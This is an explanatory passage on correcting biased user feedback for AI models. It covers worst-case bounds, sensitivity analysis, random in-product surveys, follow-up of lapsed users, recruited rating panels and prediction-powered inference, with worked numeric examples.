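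Applying the same caution to everyone who left no reaction makes the bounds almost useless. In the original example, about 859 of the 1,000 users never react, so approval of A could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Copy rates give bounds that are nearly as wide. If people copy only answers they like, a copy rate of 20% is consistent with satisfaction anywhere from 20% to 100%.

Bounds can still help a developer decide. In the example, the developer's weighted estimate of support for A was 43%, which favours B. A majority would prefer A only if at least 190 of the 300 people who left (63%) preferred it, compared with 42% of the light users who stayed. A developer who finds that implausible can choose B without settling on a single estimate.

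### Sensitivity analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst sets a limit, often written Γ, on how much the missing people may differ from similar people in the data, then calculates the range of results that limit allows. Γ = 1 means the two groups are alike, which gives a single estimate, and setting no limit gives the worst-case bounds.

In the example, 270 of the remaining light users prefer A and 380 prefer B, so their odds of preferring A are 0.71. The table allows the odds among those who left to be up to Γ times higher or lower.

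| Γ | Approval of A among all 1,000 users |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 39–49% |
| 3 | 37–51% |
| 5.6 | 34–55% |
| No limit | 31–61% |

B remains the better choice for any Γ below about 2.4. The developer can report that number and let others judge whether the people who left could plausibly differ by more.

One way to choose Γ is to use the largest difference the developer can measure between groups. Heavy users' odds of preferring A are 4, which is 5.6 times the odds for light users who stayed, so the fourth row uses 5.6. The resulting range still excludes the true value. Only 5% of the users who left prefer A, so their odds are lower than those of the light users who stayed by a factor of 13.5. People who leave because they dislike an answer may differ from the remaining users more than any two groups of remaining users differ from each other.

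Developers can apply the same idea while training a model. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a method that lets the true propensities differ from the estimated ones by up to a set amount and minimises the loss under the worst propensities within that limit. This guards against hidden causes of silence but loses some accuracy if the estimated propensities were right. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend a simpler check for their own model. They suggest moving the centres of the priors within plausible limits to see whether the answer changes greatly. If it does, they say, the data contain too little information, whichever model the analyst prefers.

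The reactions cannot show which Γ is right, for the same reason that they cannot separate satisfaction from propensity. Doing either requires some ratings from people whose presence in the data does not depend on their opinions. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes recommender systems that use a small set of such ratings to correct propensity and prediction models trained on a much larger biased set.

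## Asking a random sample of users

Random sampling can supply the ratings that the earlier methods lack. The developer sets each user's chance of being asked, so that chance is known. It is also the same for satisfied and dissatisfied users, so the developer doesn't need to explain why some users give no feedback.

Suppose the product in the example with 1,000 users has grown to a million users in the same proportions. The developer picks 400 at random and asks which style they prefer. If everyone answers, the survey will on average put approval of A at 32.5%, the true figure, with a standard error of

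√(0.325 × 0.675 / 400) = 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points. The 495 voluntary reactions in the original example missed by 38 points. The sample needs no weights, because about 20 of the 400 people will be heavy users, matching their 5% share of all users.

### Random prompts inside the product

Kapa's *User satisfaction* describes a simple random survey design for an assistant that answers questions on companies' websites. Each question has a 4% chance of triggering a survey, in which the user gives a rating from 1 to 5 and can add a comment. A user who gets one survey can't get another for 30 days.

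The 30-day rule greatly reduces the weight of heavy users. Suppose everyone in the example is eligible at the start of a month, and heavy users ask 200 questions that month while light users ask ten. A heavy user is almost certain to get a survey, and a light user has a chance of 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%. Heavy users are therefore about three times as likely to get one, although they ask 20 times as many questions. If the survey asked about style and everyone answered, approval of A would be 37%. Weighting each answer by the inverse of the user's chance of getting a survey would lower that to 32.5%. This is inverse-propensity weighting again, but the developer can calculate the chances instead of estimating them.

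Prompts can also reach people who read one answer and leave without writing a follow-up message. The prompt has to appear with the answer, though, because they won't see it after closing the window.

A developer who wants each user to count equally can sample accounts instead of questions. It picks users at random from its full list, then asks each about a randomly chosen answer they recently received. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) points out that survey programs within a company often compete for the same users, so the company has to limit how many surveys each person gets. The developer needs a record of those limits to calculate the weights, because someone who has just answered a survey about billing, for example, may have no chance of getting one about answers.

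### What developers disclose about their surveys

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes asks users how Claude is doing in the current session. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, the survey appears at random, with a set probability in each eligible session. Anthropic sets the rate remotely, except on three cloud platforms, where it is 0.5% by default. The entry does not define which sessions are eligible. Because the survey samples sessions rather than users, someone with 20 times as many eligible sessions will see about 20 times as many surveys.

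Anthropic's *Data usage* states that the survey records only the rating, and that the company cannot use the responses to train its models. A second question may ask permission to upload the transcript, but the company cannot train on those transcripts either. The ratings could show that satisfaction fell after an update, but not which answers caused the drop. Transcripts could help identify those answers, but they come only from people who agree to share them.

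Users don't see the aggregated ratings either. Benenson (2026) complains in *Introducing* that without them, programmers can't tell whether Claude is performing worse than usual or their own code is the problem. Benenson's alternative, a survey tool called Code Canary, would depend on volunteers.

ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses and asks which one the user prefers. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, quotes one wording of the prompt, which tells users they are giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT. Google's *Feedback policies* describes a similar comparison that AI Studio users "might occasionally see". Neither company appears to have published how it decides who sees a comparison. The selection may be random, or it may favor certain requests or users. Either company could correct for unequal chances of selection by weighting the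 answers, provided that everyone has some chance, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

### Reaching people who have left

Prompts inside a product miss everyone who no longer opens it. A developer can put an exit survey on the page where subscribers cancel, but people on a free plan can stop without cancelling anything. To include them, the developer has to define lapsed users, for example as people with no activity for 30 days, and write to a random sample of them.

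Asking people why they left can show whether the reason was price or quality, which their reactions to answers can't do. But training a reward model requires judgments of particular answers, and the developer may no longer have those answers to show them. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from individual Claude Code users for 30 days if they don't allow its use for improving models. Under a similar rule, a developer who wrote to users two months after they left could ask only about what they remembered.

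Contacting every silent user would be expensive, but a random part of them can be enough. Statisticians call this two-phase or double sampling. It dates from a 1946 paper, reprinted as Hansen and Hurwitz (2004), *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*. Researchers mail a questionnaire, wait, and then send interviewers to a random subsample of the people who did not reply. They combine the two sets of answers as

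(n₁ × ȳ₁ + n₀ × ȳ₀₁) / n,

where n is the size of the original sample, n₁ is the number who replied at first and n₀ the number who did not. ȳ₁ is the average among the first group, and ȳ₀₁ is the average among the non-respondents whom the interviewers reached.

Take the earlier case in which 300 of the 950 light users have left and only 5% of them prefer A. The developer draws 1,000 people at random from a much larger product with the same mix. The 700 who still use the assistant all answer a prompt, and 310 of them (44.3%) prefer A. The developer then picks 60 of the 300 who left, pays them to answer, and finds three who prefer A. The combined estimate is

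(700 × 44.3% + 300 × 5%) / 1,000 = 32.5%,

where weighting alone gave 43%. The standard error is about 1.7 points, compared with 1.5 if all 1,000 people had answered.

The follow-up still helps if a few people refuse. If six of the 60 never answered, they would represent 30 of the 1,000 people, so the range of possible results would be 3 points wide, compared with 30 points without any follow-up.

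*Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) describes how this worked for a study of nurses. Researchers mailed questionnaires to about 100,000 nurses in California and 65,000 in Pennsylvania, and 27% and 39% replied, respectively. They then drew 1,300 non-respondents at random and offered them money and a much shorter questionnaire, which about 91% answered. The last column of the table shows the total error of the combined estimate, including both bias and chance, divided by the total error of the first survey alone. A ratio below 1 means the follow-up helped.

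| Item | First respondents | Non-respondents followed up | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, California | 6.0% | 10.6% | 0.29 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher, California | 59.9% | 52.7% | 0.30 |
| Feels "used up" after work, California (1–7) | 4.19 | 4.04 | 0.53 |
| Feels burned out, Pennsylvania (1–7) | 3.24 | 3.37 | 0.65 |
| Rating of the hospital, California (1–4) | 2.18 | 2.18 | 4.31 |

The nurses who didn't answer the first survey differed from those who did in sex and education but rated their hospitals the same. For the hospital ratings, the large first survey was accurate, and the follow-up only added noise. Smith notes that nobody could have known this without the follow-up. An assistant's lapsed users may likewise differ from its current users in age or country but still want the same answers. If so, the developer could use the voluntary reactions with more confidence.

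Lapsed users of an assistant will probably be harder to reach than nurses. Some never had an account, and others may ignore email from a product they stopped using. *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* says that the design's original assumption that everyone in the follow-up answers is no longer realistic, because people and businesses have become more reluctant to take part. Statistical agencies still use the design to save money. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) reports that the Canadian Social Survey twice limited its telephone follow-up to a random subsample.

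### Recruited panels

A developer's list of accounts leaves out people who never signed up, but the developer can pay a panel that includes them and record each member's characteristics. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), they came from 75 countries and included 300-person samples from the United Kingdom and the United States, each matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants described themselves and the AI behaviour they wanted, then wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Every participant had to rate answers, so the data include people who would never press a feedback button.

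Community Alignment, another such dataset, addresses the problem that programmers mostly judge code and letter writers mostly judge prose. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's views of the same answers. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The dataset also uses sets of answers generated to differ more than usual, because models' default answers are often too similar to reveal what people disagree about.

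Quotas are weaker than random selection because matching a panel to the census on age and gender does not give everyone a known chance of joining it. People who sign up for paid online tasks may also be unusually patient readers. A sample of 300 is small, too. Even if it were random, the standard error on an evenly divided question would be 2.9 percentage points, and if heavy users made up 5% of the population, the sample would contain about 15 of them.

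Panel members may also lack a real task. Someone who asks for a cover letter just to rate it won't send it, so they may not notice that it leaves out their best qualification. Letting people write their own prompts, as PRISM did, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Panels therefore seem better suited to questions about tone or refusals than to whether code works in a large project. For the second kind of question, a developer could recruit panel members at random from its own users and pay them to rate answers during their ordinary work.

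### Correcting predictions with a small survey

A few hundred answers can estimate an average, but they can't train a reward model for every kind of request. Recommender platforms have dealt with this by training models on the answers they collect to predict how everyone else would have answered. YouTube does this with surveys of some viewers about videos (*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, 2024), and Facebook has used similar models to predict whether users would call a post "worth your time".

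*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a newsletter platform that surveys readers weekly because many of them read only the headlines, so their clicks don't show whether they were satisfied. Surveys would be useful for an AI assistant for the same reason, since a closed chat window doesn't show whether the user was satisfied either.

An assistant's developer could apply a similar predictor to all its logs, but the predictor will make mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to measure those mistakes on the surveyed cases and subtract them from the overall estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general form:

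estimate = λ × (average prediction in the logs) + average in the survey of (answer − λ × prediction).

The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions. With λ = 0, it is just the survey average.

Suppose a predictor trained on voluntary reactions puts average approval of A at 70% across a million users. The developer surveys 400 of them at random. The predictions for these 400 average 71%, but only 33% say they prefer A. With λ = 1, the estimate is

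70% + (33% − 71%) = 32%.

The predictor is wrong by 38 points, and the survey corrects for this. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the predictor is, as long as the surveyed users are a random sample of the users in the logs.

Better predictions reduce the number of people the developer needs to ask. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the required sample shrinks by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictor explains. If the predictor explains half of the variation, surveying 200 users gives about the same precision as surveying 400 without predictions. In the example, knowing only whether someone is a heavy or light user would explain about 5% of the variation, so the developer would still need to survey about 380. Bad predictions can make the original method less precise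 than the survey alone, so *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data.

The survey answers used to train the predictor should not also be used to measure its errors. Song, Kluger and colleagues found in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) that this reuse makes confidence intervals too narrow. When there is only one small survey, Zrnic and Candès propose in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) training several predictors, each with a different part of the survey left out, and measuring each one's errors on the part left out. They found this consistently more precise than setting aside one part of the survey for training.

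A random survey can also make ordinary thumbs ratings easier to interpret. The earlier topic received 30 thumbs-up and 70 thumbs-down per 1,000 answers, but quality could not be determined from those counts alone. If users in a random survey are satisfied with 75% of the answers, then 4% of satisfied users and 28% of dissatisfied ones must be reacting. The developer can use those rates to interpret later ratings on the topic until something changes users' habits, such as moving the button.

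Correcting an overall average doesn't correct the predictions for each kind of request. If 400 survey answers cover 20 kinds equally, each kind has 20 answers and a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The developer can sample rare kinds more heavily, provided it records the chances of selection and weights the answers accordingly when it combines them.

### Refusals and interruptions

Inviting users at random doesn't guarantee a random sample of respondents. The Facebook survey discussed earlier overestimated COVID-19 vaccination, even though Facebook invited a random sample of its active adult users each day. *Leveraging 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey* explains that the invitations appeared in users' news feeds and that about 40,000 people took part daily. *COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy January-May 2021 among 18–64 year old US adults*, which used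 these data, notes that vaccinated people were still over-represented after the researchers weighted responses by age, gender and state.

The same thing could happen with an assistant. Suppose that light users who prefer A are twice as likely to answer a survey as those who prefer B. Among the light users who answer, support for A would be 46% instead of 30%. After weighting heavy and light users correctly, the developer would estimate 48% overall instead of 32.5%. Song and colleagues found that when answers are missing for reasons like this, prediction-powered methods and the survey alone are both biased.

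*USM* (2024) describes a video platform that trained a model to predict who would submit a survey, because some users were more willing than others. Like other weighting methods, this can't correct for a link between willingness and opinion that the recorded data don't capture. Following up with people who refused can reveal such a link, and this is easier than with voluntary reactions because the developer has a list of everyone it asked.

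Some users can't be sampled because of their privacy settings. For example, turning off telemetry in Claude Code also turns off the session survey by default. Employers can survey some of these users themselves. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* lets administrators of Enterprise accounts ask their own users short questions and read the aggregated answers, though the administrators would still choose whom to ask.

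Prompts also interrupt people, and some users respond in ways that damage the data. The user who posted about ChatGPT's comparisons deletes the chat whenever one appears. In *Incorrect use of UI/UX when choosing "Which response do you prefer?"*, a programmer complains about having to choose between two blocks of code before they can copy and test either, so the vote can reflect only how the code looks. A better design would let people test both answers first and skip the question if they have no opinion.

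How often a developer has to interrupt users depends mostly on the response rate. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* cites an average response rate of 0.75% for online surveys. To get 400 answers a week at that rate, a developer has to ask about 53,000 people, so in a product with a million weekly users, each person would get a survey about every 19 weeks. If 20% answered, the developer would need to ask only 2,000 people a week, and each person would get a survey about once every ten years.
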